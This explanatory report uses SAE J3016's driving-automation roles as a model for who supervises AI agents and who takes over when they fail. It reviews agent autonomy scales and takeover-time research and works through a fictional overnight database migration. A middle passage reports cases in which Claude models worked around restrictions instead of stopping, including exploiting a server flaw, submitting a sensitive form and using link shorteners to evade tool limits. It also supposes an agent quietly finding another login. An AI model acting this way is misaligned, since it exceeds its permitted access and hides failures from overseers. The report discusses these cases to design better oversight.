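# SAE J3016's driving roles as a model for responsibility over AI agents

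## How SAE J3016 divides driving between person and system

SAE J3016 is a technical document that sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5, by which parts of the driving a person does and which a machine does. SAE International, an association of more than 128,000 engineers and other technical experts, first issued it in January 2014. Most people know it only as "the SAE levels", but the levels depend on the definitions set out in the document.

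People who write about AI agents (software built on AI models that takes actions such as running code, sending email or making purchases) turn to J3016 because agents, like automated cars, do most of the work but need somebody to supervise them or step in when they get stuck. J3016 already names those jobs and provides a way to tell which one a person holds at a given moment.

The definitions below come from the April 2021 edition of SAE International's J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published a technically equivalent version the same year. J3016 defines terms and imposes no requirements, so a car cannot pass or fail it.

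### The driving task

The central term is the dynamic driving task, meaning all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. SAE International lists six subtasks:

1. Steering.
2. Speeding up and slowing down.
3. Monitoring the driving environment, which includes detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response to them.
4. Carrying out that response.
5. Planning manoeuvres.
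6. Making the vehicle noticeable to others with lights, horn, signals or gestures.

SAE J3016 groups monitoring and responding under "object and event detection and response", the category that separates level 2 from level 3.

SAE J3016 bases the list on a division of driving into three kinds of effort, taken from a 1985 paper by J.A. Michon. Operational effort covers split-second actions, such as the small corrections that keep a car in its lane. Tactical effort covers manoeuvring during the trip, including deciding whether to overtake, what speed to choose and when to check the mirrors. Strategic effort covers trip planning, which means deciding whether to go, when, where and by what route. The dynamic driving task includes operational and tactical effort but not strategic effort.

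Choosing the destination is not part of the driving task at any level. Even at level 5, a person enters an address and the car drives there. Navigation software may pick the route, and a fleet of driverless taxis may automate when trips happen and even where they go. SAE International still counts these decisions as the user's, because the software is serving purposes a person or company has set.

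A system also has to perform its part of the task on a sustained basis to count as driving automation. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged. Conventional cruise control does not qualify either, because it holds a speed without responding to other traffic. A car with only these two features is at level 0.

### The six levels

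J3016 uses two more terms to sort systems into levels. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work, such as types of road, weather, speeds and times of day. The fallback is the response when the system fails or leaves that domain. A person may take over the driving or stop the vehicle safely, or the system may stop it safely itself.

| Level | Who controls steering and speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who performs the fallback | Is the operational design domain limited? |
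|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | Driver and system (the system does one of the two) | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 2: Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver | Yes |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user, who then becomes the driver | Yes |
| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Yes |
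| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | No |

At levels 1 and 2 the person is still driving. The system recognises some objects and events and misses others, so the driver has to watch both the road and the system, and correct the system's mistakes. J3016's word for this is "supervise". From level 3 upwards the system performs the whole dynamic driving task while it is on, and J3016 calls it an automated driving system.

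A level 2 car and a level 3 car may look the same from the outside, since both steer, accelerate and brake without anybody touching the controls. The role of the person inside differs more than the step from 2 to 3 suggests, because they must watch the road throughout at level 2 but may stop watching it at level 3.

A system's level alone is a poor guide to how hard it was to engineer. SAE International points out that level 4 vehicles have existed for decades, as airport shuttles running on fixed courses behind barriers. A level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is harder to build because its operational design domain is much more complex. An accurate description therefore gives both the level and the domain. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that operates only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour.

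Level 5 removes the limits in any conditions a typical human driver could handle. A level 5 car can still stop and wait in a white-out snowstorm or at a flooded road. It can also stay level 5 if its maker confines it to the United States for legal or business reasons rather than technical ones.

The levels apply to features, and one car can have features at several levels. It might offer level 1 cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead, a level 2 highway assistant, a level 3 traffic-jam feature and level 4 valet parking. The person's role can change during a trip as they switch these features on and off.

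SAE J3016 avoids the word "autonomous" because in law it suggests self-government, while even the most advanced system follows its algorithms and obeys its users' commands. The standard also advises against saying that a driver or a system "has control". The phrase has too many legal and popular meanings, and saying that the driver lacks control may wrongly suggest that the person has lost all authority over the vehicle. The standard's preferred wording names the subtask and who or what performs it.

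### When the system cannot go on

People often run together four things that J3016 keeps apart.

In normal operation, the system works properly inside its operational design domain and performs the dynamic driving task. Performing the fallback is a separate ability, and a system can have either ability without the other. A level 3 system may drive well through an hour of stop-and-go traffic but have no dependable way to get off the road when a sensor fails.

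A minimal risk condition is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The fallback is the action that may lead to this state. When an automated driving system performs the fallback, it always tries to reach a minimal risk condition, for example by stopping in its lane, stopping on the shoulder or driving back to the depot. A person performing the fallback can instead keep driving if the car still works.

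The failure mitigation strategy belongs to the vehicle, not to the automated driving system. It brings the car to a controlled stop in its path if a level 3 user keeps ignoring a request to take over, or if a catastrophic failure, such as a complete loss of power, disables the automated driving system. The result can look just like a minimal risk condition. A car stopped in its lane with its hazard lamps flashing could be an example of either, depending on what happened in the preceding minute. SAE J3016 separates the two because the automated driving system has switched off or stopped functioning by the time failure mitigation starts, so the stop cannot count as part of that system's fallback. The standard leaves failure mitigation outside its taxonomy.

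At level 3, the fallback-ready user performs the fallback. SAE International defines this user as someone who is properly qualified and able to operate the vehicle, and who is receptive to the system's requests to intervene and to evident vehicle failures. A request to intervene is an alert that the user must promptly perform the fallback. Until the system issues one or the vehicle evidently fails, the user does not have to supervise anything.

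Receptivity distinguishes this role from a driver's. It means being able to notice and respond to an alert or an obvious failure without having watched for it. SAE J3016 compares this to a fire alarm, which a person can notice ringing without having monitored it. A driver using level 1 cruise control, by contrast, is supposed to be watching the road and the system already, not waiting for a signal.

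The fallback-ready user's duty to notice failures is limited. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to one side, the user should feel that and act, whether or not the system has issued an alert. If the glass drops out of a side mirror on a free-flowing highway, the user need not notice, because the loss is not apparent to them and does not affect the system's driving. J3016 assumes that a fallback-ready user will respond appropriately, but experiments are needed to test whether people can.

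A person can also help from a distance, and J3016 distinguishes between advising the vehicle and driving it. Remote assistance is information or advice that a distant person gives a driverless vehicle so that it can continue its trip when it meets a situation it cannot manage. Suppose a level 4 vehicle stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over. The remote assistant looks through the vehicle's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. In another of J3016's examples, the assistant supplies a new path around unannounced roadworks. In both cases, the automated driving system does all of the driving.

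A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates in real time and can overrule the system. J3016 does not count remote driving as driving automation. A remote fallback-ready user waits at a distance for a request to intervene and becomes a remote driver on taking over. People in a company's control room could therefore fill any of these roles, and the company would have to look at what each person does to know which. Someone who sends vehicles out or sets their destinations is doing a separate job that J3016 calls dispatching, even if the same employee also gives remote assistance.

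### A traffic jam and a crash scene

In one of the drafters' examples, a woman drives onto a freeway, meets heavy traffic and switches on a level 3 traffic-jam feature. Until then she is the driver, responsible for checking that the vehicle is ready and deciding whether to use the feature. Once the feature is on, she becomes the fallback-ready user. The system performs the whole dynamic driving task, and she can read her messages.

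Further along, the car reaches a crash scene that the feature cannot handle. The feature issues a request to intervene and keeps driving for "at least several seconds". SAE J3016 gives no exact figure. Elsewhere it requires the request to come in "sufficient time" for an appropriate response, which leaves the manufacturer to decide how long that is.

Suppose she responds by taking over the entire driving task, which makes her the driver again. She steers around the crash and continues down the freeway. This response is the fallback, and it involves no minimal risk condition because the car works and doesn't need to stop. If the car were inoperable, the appropriate response would be to bring it to a safe stop.

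Now suppose she does not respond to the level 3 system's request for help. The system has no guaranteed way of finishing the job alone. J3016 says the vehicle "may" have a failure mitigation strategy, which would bring it to a controlled stop in its lane and turn on the hazard lamps. (J3016's example is a traffic jam that clears, taking the feature outside its operational design domain, but the sequence is the same.) The definition of level 3 does not require manufacturers to include such a strategy, and a car stopped in a live lane is hardly safe.

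Some level 3 features can reach a minimal risk condition in favourable circumstances, for instance by pulling onto an adjacent shoulder if there is a clear one. They are still level 3 because a level 4 system must be able to reach that condition whenever it needs to within its domain. A feature that can do so most of the time still depends on the person the rest of the time.

With a level 4 feature in the same car, the woman would be a passenger, even in the driver's seat. The system might still alert her that it is about to reach its limit and invite her to drive. J3016 does not class that alert as a request to intervene, because safety does not depend on her response. If she is asleep, the system performs the fallback itself, for example by pulling onto the shoulder, turning on the hazard lamps and calling roadside assistance.

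The person's power to take the wheel also differs between levels 3 and 4. A level 3 system must hand over control immediately when the person asks, since she may have felt a broken suspension part that the system cannot detect. A level 4 system may delay the handover, for example until it has finished a tight bend or left a close-packed convoy that a human could not safely drive in. Some level 4 vehicles do not let a person drive at all.

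### How to read the levels

J3016 assigns roles according to the system's design, regardless of how people behave. A driver who stops watching the road while using level 1 cruise control is still the driver, and is neglecting the role. Likewise, SAE International still counts a level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep as the fallback-ready user, even though that person can no longer respond to anything. The term therefore describes what a person is supposed to do under the system's design and instructions, and doesn't guarantee that anyone in the car is ready.

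A feature's level also comes from its design. The manufacturer assigns the level using its knowledge from development and testing, and SAE J3016 says that no complete set of tests could establish it from outside. A feature designed for level 5 stays at level 5 even if it fails on one particular road, and a level 4 prototype stays at level 4 while a test driver supervises it.

This does not let a manufacturer choose any level it likes. If a feature sometimes relies on a remote person to perform the fallback, it is by definition level 3, and anyone who knows the design can point out that calling it level 4 is a mistake. The mistake does not show that the feature is unsafe, because the levels do not rate performance. SAE J3016 also describes the levels as technical rather than legal.

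Finally, the levels are nominal, so the numbers label different arrangements without ranking them. Level 4 is not "better" than level 3, as the airport shuttle shows. There are also no fractional levels, because a "level 2.5" feature would leave it unclear whether the person has to watch the road, which the levels are meant to settle. Numbering the categories from 0 to 5 makes it easy to read them as a ranking, and SAE J3016 devotes a good part of its commentary to discouraging that reading.

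### The editions and the current revision

The definition of the person's role at level 3 changed between 2014 and 2021. The first version, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), was an information report without complete definitions for the lower levels. A summary table from the same year, SAE International's *Automated Driving* (2014), assigned the level 3 fallback to a "human driver" and used "driving modes" where the later text uses "operational design domain". SAE International's *J3016* (2016) clarified levels 0 to 2. By 2021, the person waiting at level 3 was defined as a fallback-ready user, who becomes a driver only when they take over. The 2021 revision also clarified the distinction between levels 3 and 4 and added the terms for remote support, according to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving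 Automation* (2021).

Regulators and other standards bodies have since adopted the role of fallback-ready user, sometimes with changes. California DMV's *Adopted Regulatory Text, Article 3.8* defines it in nearly the same words as J3016 but requires the person to be in the driver's seat, which rules out a remote user. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2026), a standard for level 3 motorway systems, depends on a fallback-ready user being present.

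SAE International has finished revising the text, while ISO is still working on its revision. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), dated 20 September 2026, keeps levels 0 to 5 and gives them plainer short descriptions. In these descriptions, the level 3 system drives in certain conditions, and a person has to take the wheel after an alert or an obvious fault in the vehicle. At level 4, human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk". The new edition cautions that these descriptions are not the definitions and that the document is not a safety standard.

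ISO's work on the standard is slower. The German standards body DIN's project page, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, dates the start of the work to 8 August 2023. In September 2026 the British standards body's catalogue still listed the 2021 ISO/SAE document of the same title as current and under review. California DMV's draft regulation, *Modified Regulatory Text, Article 3.7* (2025), cites the April 2021 edition by name, so a new edition from SAE International would not by itself change the meaning of levels 3, 4 and 5 in that text.

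## Applying the driving roles to AI agents

Researchers have proposed several scales for grading the autonomy of AI agents, and some took the idea from J3016. The scales mostly keep the numbered levels but leave out the parts of the standard that specify who acts when the system cannot continue.

### What the agent scales keep and what they drop

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, adapt the SAE levels into six grades of autonomy, A.0 to A.5. They replace the driver with a "principal", the person or people directing the agent. At A.2 the principal "must remain engaged and be ready to take control at any time". At A.3 the agent does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input on critical points. At A.4 the agent does everything in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in all others. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also grade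 agents on how much they can change their surroundings, how complex their goals are and how many kinds of task they can do.

A.2 combines two jobs that J3016 separates, the level 2 driver's job of staying engaged and the level 3 user's job of being ready to take control. As a result, no grade describes a person who may look away but must take control when asked. The A.3 principal supplies answers, which is closer to remote assistance than to taking over. The "certain circumstances" in A.4 could describe an operational design domain, but the scale doesn't define a safe state for the agent to reach when those circumstances end.

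Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also want oversight to increase with autonomy, so that an A.4 agent may need continuous monitoring and a means of overriding it. Under J3016, human supervision decreases as the automation level rises, so an A.4 agent and a level 4 car could place very different demands on people despite sharing a number. The abstract of a later version of their paper, which The Living Library has reposted, keeps the same four dimensions.

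*A Survey of Data Agents* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) borrows more openly, sorting data agents into levels 0 to 5 "inspired by SAE J3016". Data agents are systems built on language models that manage, clean and analyse data. The motive was partly accountability, since it may be unclear whether the operator or the vendor is responsible if a data agent leaks data.

A level 3 data agent designs and runs its own data pipelines under human supervision. In J3016, nobody supervises at level 3, so the user of a level 3 data agent is in the position of a level 2 driver. Anyone who knew the car levels and saw "L3" on such a product might conclude, wrongly, that they could stop watching. At level 4, humans become onlookers and the data agent finds its own problems to work on. At level 5, it invents new methods, whereas J3016's level 5 only removes the limits on where a system can drive. None of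 the data agent level definitions specifies who performs the fallback or describes a safe state.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, don't mention or cite J3016 at all. Yet their scale is in one way closer to it, because they define each level by the user's role:

1. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
2. A collaborator shares the work and can take over the agent's part at any time.
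3. A consultant gives feedback and preferences.
4. An approver deals with obstacles and signs off on consequential actions.
5. An observer can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, so a developer could use the same capable model to build an agent at any of the five levels. The approver most resembles J3016's fallback-ready user, since the system contacts each of them only when it needs them. But an approver removes the obstacle and lets the agent continue instead of taking over the work. Only the collaborator level requires a control that lets the user take over. The paper lists what should happen after someone uses an agent's off-switch as an open question.

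Feng and colleagues also propose "autonomy certificates". A third party would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and "operational environment". The developer would have to renew the certificate if any of these changed. The specified environment would partly serve the same purpose as an operational design domain.

### A database migration, role by role

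The fictional example below shows what the full set of J3016 terms would add. The mapping is this report's own and comes from neither J3016 nor the papers above. The risk is real. Among the warnings of 2025, Partnership on AI counts two cases in which agentic tools wiped entire databases.

A retailer wants an agent to move its customer database to a new server overnight. The head of data chooses the database, the night and the destination, which are strategic decisions in J3016's terms. At 22:00 the website stops accepting changes to customer accounts, so that the old database doesn't change while the agent copies it. The agent copies the records in batches of 50,000, converts them to the new format and compares each batch with the original. When every batch matches, it switches the website to the new database. Customers must be able to change their accounts again by 06:00.

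| J3016 term | In the migration |
|---|---|
| Dynamic driving task | Copying, converting and comparing batches; retrying after dropped connections; switching the website over |
| Operational design domain | 41 listed tables on two named servers, between 22:00 and 05:15 |
| No equivalent: permitted tools and data | The agent may read the old database, write to the new one and run the switch-over script. It may not delete records, read card numbers, create logins or use the internet |
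| Request to intervene | A phone alert if a batch fails its comparison twice, a server refuses an action, an unlisted table turns up or the work will overrun 05:15 |
| Evident failure | The website goes down |
| Fallback-ready user | The database engineer on duty, awake and at a laptop, with her own login to both servers |
| Time to take over | 15 minutes |
| Minimal risk condition (before the switch) | The website runs on the old database and accepts changes, the new database is closed to users, and a log lists what the agent copied |

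The last safe time for an alert is 05:15, because the engineer has 15 minutes to respond and restoring the old arrangement by 06:00 takes another 30. The 15 minutes is an assumption that the company ought to test in a drill. It is longer than the "several seconds" in J3016's traffic-jam example because the agent can stop starting new batches and wait, which a car in moving traffic can't do.

The engineer may read or watch a film, but she must stay awake, so her night is more demanding than an ordinary on-call shift, when she could sleep with her phone by the bed.

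Suppose that a batch fails its comparison twice at 02:40. The agent starts no new batch and sends the alert. The engineer finds 88 customers whose dates of birth don't fit the new format. She might tell the agent to set those records aside and carry on, which resembles remote assistance because the agent still does all of the work. She performs the fallback only if she logs in and runs the remaining batches herself, or stops for the night and restores the old arrangement, which is the minimal risk condition.

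If the engineer hasn't responded by 02:55, a timer that runs separately from the agent cancels the agent's login and reopens customer accounts on the old database. This corresponds to a vehicle's failure mitigation strategy, so the migration remains at level 3. If the agent could restore the old arrangement itself from any point in the migration, it would be at level 4 and the engineer wouldn't need to stay awake.

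### Where the fit fails

The example is tidier than most work that companies give to agents, and even here the driving terms fit badly in four places.

One difference is the choice of subgoals. J3016 leaves the purpose of the trip to a person and lets the system choose manoeuvres, which works because a car has a fairly small and familiar set of them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel divide planning into strategic, tactical and operational levels, the same three words J3016 uses, but they describe how an AI system could handle all three. The migration agent has to finish by morning. It could skip the comparisons to save time, or merge customers who look like duplicates so that the totals agree. Neither choice changes the agent's goal, but the head of data would expect to be asked about both. The company can forbid these two shortcuts in advance, but it can't list every other shortcut the agent might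 take.

The edge of the domain is also hard to specify, and an agent may not detect that it has crossed it. A car can measure its speed and often the rain, but much of an agent's domain consists of facts about what the data mean and which systems are connected. A comments field in one of the 41 listed tables might contain customers' medical details that nobody at the company knew about, and the agent's batch comparison would not flag them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models got into real outside systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet.

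Stopping can also do harm. A minimal risk condition assumes that there is a stopped state with less risk than carrying on. If the retailer had switched customers to the new server in batches, stopping at 02:40 would have left some customers on each server and the call centre unsure which record was current. This problem doesn't arise in the example because the old database is left untouched and all customers are switched at the end.

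Even so, the safe state changes at the switch. Customers then start saving new addresses and orders in the new database, and going back to the old one would lose them. After that, it is safer to freeze changes on the new server and wait for the engineer. The company therefore needs a minimal risk condition for each stage of the job. Some tasks may not have one. An agent that has emailed half the customers the wrong bill can stop, but it can't recall the emails.

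The fourth problem is the most serious, because level 3 relies on a system that notices it is in trouble and reports it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, gives reason to doubt that current agents do this dependably. The report groups Claude's unintended actions into four categories:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
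- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get round limits in its own tool for fetching web pages.

Most cases were what Anthropic calls persistence, according to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026). In these cases, Claude could not finish the task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The cases the report describes in detail arose in ordinary work such as web searches and filling in forms. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) also reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

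In the migration, the equivalent would be a server that refuses the agent's login. The plan calls for an alert, but a persistent agent looks for another login and carries on, so the engineer never receives one. She also has no evident failure to notice, because the batches keep arriving and the website stays up.

Anthropic's cases all involve failures, so they can't show how often Claude stops when it should. The instructions were also partly to blame. Anthropic thinks some of the failures might not have happened if the tasks had clearly stated the target, the permitted actions and the network boundaries, which is a good argument for writing down an operational design domain. But people give agents vague tasks every day, and Anthropic also relies on other defences, including further training and classifiers (programs that screen for bad behaviour). The retailer would do better to have the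 server alert the engineer whenever it refuses an action, so that the alert doesn't depend on what the agent does next.

### The case against fixed levels

In *Toward Adaptive Categories*, Engin and Hand (2025) object to fixed levels altogether, because the same unmodified language model can both summarise articles and support clinical decisions. They propose "dimensional governance", which tracks a system's position on three continuous scales: how much authority it has over decisions, how far it operates without people, and how responsibility is distributed.

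One of their examples is credit scoring. Lenders continued to class their algorithms as decision-support tools even as human reviewers increasingly deferred to the results, until the algorithms were in effect making the decisions. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, makes a narrower complaint that the single ladders popular among programmers measure how far somebody trusts one agent, while many programmers now run a group of agents at once.

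J3016's levels apply to driving automation features rather than whole cars, which addresses the point about language models. In the same way, the level applies to the retailer's migration rather than to the language model underneath it.

The credit example is harder to resolve. By J3016's logic, a reviewer who approves everything is still the reviewer, just as a level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user. The role depends on who is supposed to decide, so the lender would need another way to find out who actually does.

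Still, discrete roles have a practical advantage over a continuous scale. When the phone rings at 02:40, the engineer needs to know whether the problem is hers, and she could not work that out from an autonomy score of 0.6. J3016 rules out fractional levels for much the same reason. Engin and Hand accept much of this, writing that categories remain essential for making decisions and that rules which change too quickly cause confusion. They want to base the categories on measurements, as doctors do when they use a body mass index of 25 or 30 as the threshold for a diagnosis.

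The two approaches can work together. The retailer could assign the engineer a definite role and also record how often she changes what the agent proposes. If that figure fell to almost zero, the retailer could investigate and then reassign the role from a stated date. The engineer would know her job on any given night, and the retailer might notice if that job had become a formality.

### Assigning a level or scoring it

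Under J3016, the manufacturer assigns the level of driving automation. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) propose that outsiders instead score an AI agent's autonomy by reading its code, without having to run it.

Three researchers scored ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. They gave each application a low, middle or high score on five attributes: the actions it can take, the environment it runs in, how freely its component agents interact, whether it consults a human, and how well people can monitor it. Seven got the highest autonomy score for human involvement, meaning their agents never consult the user. The scorers agreed fairly well overall, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Kappa for actions was only 0.30, partly because developers can add custom tools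 that are hard to assess.

The score for human involvement depends largely on one setting, which tells the agent to seek human input always, only when deciding whether to finish, or never. Even when it is set to "always", the agent may continue after a delay without a human answer if the developer has supplied an automatic reply.

An inspector could learn from the migration agent's code whether it waits for the engineer and what it does after 15 minutes, but not whether she was awake. Cihon and colleagues name fallback as one of the things that distinguish the driving levels, but they leave scoring it to future work, so their scores can't yet separate an agent at level 3 from one at level 4.

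Feng and colleagues object that code can't capture how a user and an agent interact. They would run the agent on a set of tasks without help, then add more human involvement in each round until it passes. This measures how much help the agent needed on those tasks, but it can't determine who has to be available on the night of the migration, when the agent may encounter a fault the tests didn't include.

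Tests and code inspection are more useful for checking a level that somebody has already assigned. If the retailer's supplier advertised the migration agent as level 4, but its code made it wait indefinitely for an engineer after a failed batch, an inspector could point to that line and say the label was wrong.

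## Whether a person can take over when asked

Level 3 depends on a chain of events:

1. The system detects that it is in trouble while there is still time to act.
2. The person notices the alert and knows that it is meant for them.
3. They work out what is going on.
4. They respond competently before anybody comes to harm.

If each of the four steps succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain would succeed only about 81% of the time. Researchers have measured in great detail how quickly drivers respond to an alert, but they know much less about the first and third steps.

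### What automation does to the person in reserve

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), long before carmakers faced it. She studied industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator took over in abnormal conditions. Designers automated whatever they knew how to automate and left the rest to the operator, who therefore had to handle the hardest situations with little recent practice at routine control.

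Bainbridge thought several abilities would suffer. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator may overshoot and then struggle to tell whether odd readings come from the fault or from his own handling. He also finds it harder to recall knowledge of the plant that he rarely needs. And he lacks a sense of what the process has been doing. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this sense, but someone who has to take over suddenly can't.

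Citing vigilance experiments from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. She proposed an automatic alarm, but asked who would notice if it stopped working.

Level 3 relies on the same remedy, an alarm, which does nothing about fading skill or missing knowledge of the situation. An alarm also doesn't help if the system masks the failure. Bainbridge pointed out that automatic control can do this by correcting for a failure until the process is beyond control. A car that keeps steering against a slowly failing part could mask the fault in the same way.

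Bainbridge argues from earlier studies and examples. One important difference is that most people who use a level 3 feature, unlike plant operators, still regularly do the task by hand, because they drive themselves on other roads. But Bainbridge also worried that the first operators of automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by hand, which their successors would never acquire. The same could happen to drivers if automated driving became common enough.

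### How long drivers take

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. They measured takeover time from the alert, or from the event on the road that required action, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The experiments' 520 average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

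Some of the variation came from what drivers were doing and how the car alerted them:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Having more time available | 1.35 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert (few studies) | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone (few studies) | 1.41 seconds faster |
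| Taking over for the second time | 1.00 second faster |

Drivers take over faster with practice, which suggests that the overall average takeover time is too low for ordinary use. Participants in many of the experiments took over repeatedly in one session, whereas a car owner might go months between alerts.

Much of this research put drivers in urgent situations. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton studied unhurried handovers in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017). They had 26 people aged 20 to 52 drive a simulator at 70 miles per hour, with and without a distracting task. The drivers needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take control, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 60 metres in 1.9 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

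The slowest drivers may have been able to take over sooner. Zhang and colleagues point out that people who have time tend to use it, perhaps to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. The longest average takeover time in their collection came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

The "several seconds" in J3016's traffic-jam example would cover the 2.72-second average but not a driver who needs 25 seconds. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, gives drivers more time. Under the text adopted in 2020, if the driver doesn't respond, the car normally starts its stopping manoeuvre at least ten seconds after the alert. Ten seconds is adequate according to a 2017 review of 17 studies, which Zhang and colleagues cite. Since January 2023 an amendment has allowed speeds of up to 130 kilometres per hour, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). At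 that speed, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds.

### What the average leaves out

If 99 of 100 drivers take over in 2.5 seconds and one takes 25, the average is 2.7 seconds, almost exactly the figure in the meta-analysis, yet the one slow driver may account for all the crashes. If that driver never responds, there is no takeover time to include, so the average falls to 2.5 seconds and the group looks faster.

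Zhang and colleagues note that some study participants didn't react and that the reported average times leave them out. Groups with slower averages also tended to vary more, so the averages give some information about the spread. But crashes may come from very rare cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, and the team warns against using its results to decide how much warning is safe.

A driver can respond quickly but badly. Some experimenters measure takeover time up to the moment the driver turns the wheel by two degrees or presses the brake pedal a tenth of the way, so a driver who swerves into the next lane without looking would record a fast time. Several of the pooled studies found fast but hazardous braking or steering when drivers had little time or a heavy mental workload. A more recent review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang et al., 2025),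 covers takeover performance as well as takeover time and the time available.

The evidence has two other gaps. Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car, and people in a simulator know they can't get hurt, so they may hurry less. Also, 486 of the 520 averages came from conditions with an alert, so these experiments mostly started after the system had detected the problem. A manufacturer can't use them to estimate how often a system would detect a problem on the road.

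### Whether drivers know the job is theirs

An alert works better if the person hearing it already knows that they are the fallback. People may not learn this from J3016's numbered levels. For *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with seven European experts and examined news coverage, advertising and owners' manuals to see how people use J3016.

Kim and colleagues concluded that drivers encounter the SAE levels in the media and at the dealership, where the numbers can serve as selling points. Manufacturers use the levels in marketing and to set rough goals for new models. Yet the manuals that Kim and colleagues checked for level 2 systems, including Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise, used the makers' product names and did not mention the levels. Policymakers use the levels to explain automation to the public but refer to specific functions instead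 when they write rules.

Some suppliers also advertise "L2+", which makes a system that needs constant supervision sound nearly like level 3. Kim and colleagues would replace the numbers with named modes, such as "assisted driving" and "supervised automation". Their evidence about drivers is thin, because the workshop participants were researchers and policymakers who discussed drivers' needs on their behalf. They also cite more direct evidence from a survey taken before any level 3 car had entered the European market, in which 92% of European consumers believed that they could already buy a self-driving car.

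Kim and colleagues also report Stayton and Stilgoe's 2020 objection that the levels present automation as steadily replacing human tasks, with more automation being better. J3016 says that its levels are not a ranking, but the objection about replacing tasks is harder to answer because level 3 also adds one. The system takes over watching the road, and the person must now be able to understand a traffic situation from scratch within seconds, a task no ordinary driver has.

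Inagaki and Sheridan (2019), cited in the same discussion, argue that level 3 poorly captures the driver's actual authority and involvement. This weakness is clearest when nobody answers the alert, because J3016 leaves the car's response optional.

### What a manufacturer can do

Regulation 157 fills that last gap. According to MarkLines, an automotive information service, it requires the system to be able to stop the car if the driver doesn't respond. It also requires the car to shut off its built-in entertainment screens as soon as it issues the alert. That should help the driver pay attention, but it doesn't affect a phone the driver is holding.

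Cameras that monitor the driver could detect someone who has fallen asleep and prompt an earlier alert or a stop. They are less useful for the third step, because a driver can look at the road without understanding it.

Longer warnings would help more people if the car can detect the problem early enough. A car can easily announce a motorway exit a minute ahead, but a sensor can fail without notice. Zhang and colleagues recommend longer-range sensors and cars that share information. They also recommend training drivers to take over, which fits both Bainbridge's argument and the finding that drivers were a full second faster on their second attempt.

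Bainbridge recommended an automatic stop wherever shutting down is simple and inexpensive. She added that a process that can fail within seconds needs a dependable automatic response, and that it should not be built without one if the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A car on a motorway can fail that fast, but a feature that could always stop the car automatically within its domain would be at level 4, not level 3.

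That is the argument for skipping level 3. A manufacturer could stay at level 2, with the driver always watching, until it can build level 4. But level 2 has the full vigilance problem, since it asks people to watch a system that seldom makes a mistake. Level 4 may also be possible only on a small set of roads, so drivers would lose a feature that handles traffic jams well to avoid a rare bad handover.

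Remote assistance, which Waymo uses for its driverless taxis, removes most of the time pressure because the vehicle can stop and wait for advice. The remote assistant still has to understand an unfamiliar scene, but a slow answer usually causes a delay rather than a crash. This works only because the vehicle can stay safe while it waits, which a level 3 car isn't guaranteed to do.

### How people supervise AI agents

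An agent's overseer often has more time to take over than a driver does. The best data on how overseers use that time come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and running software.

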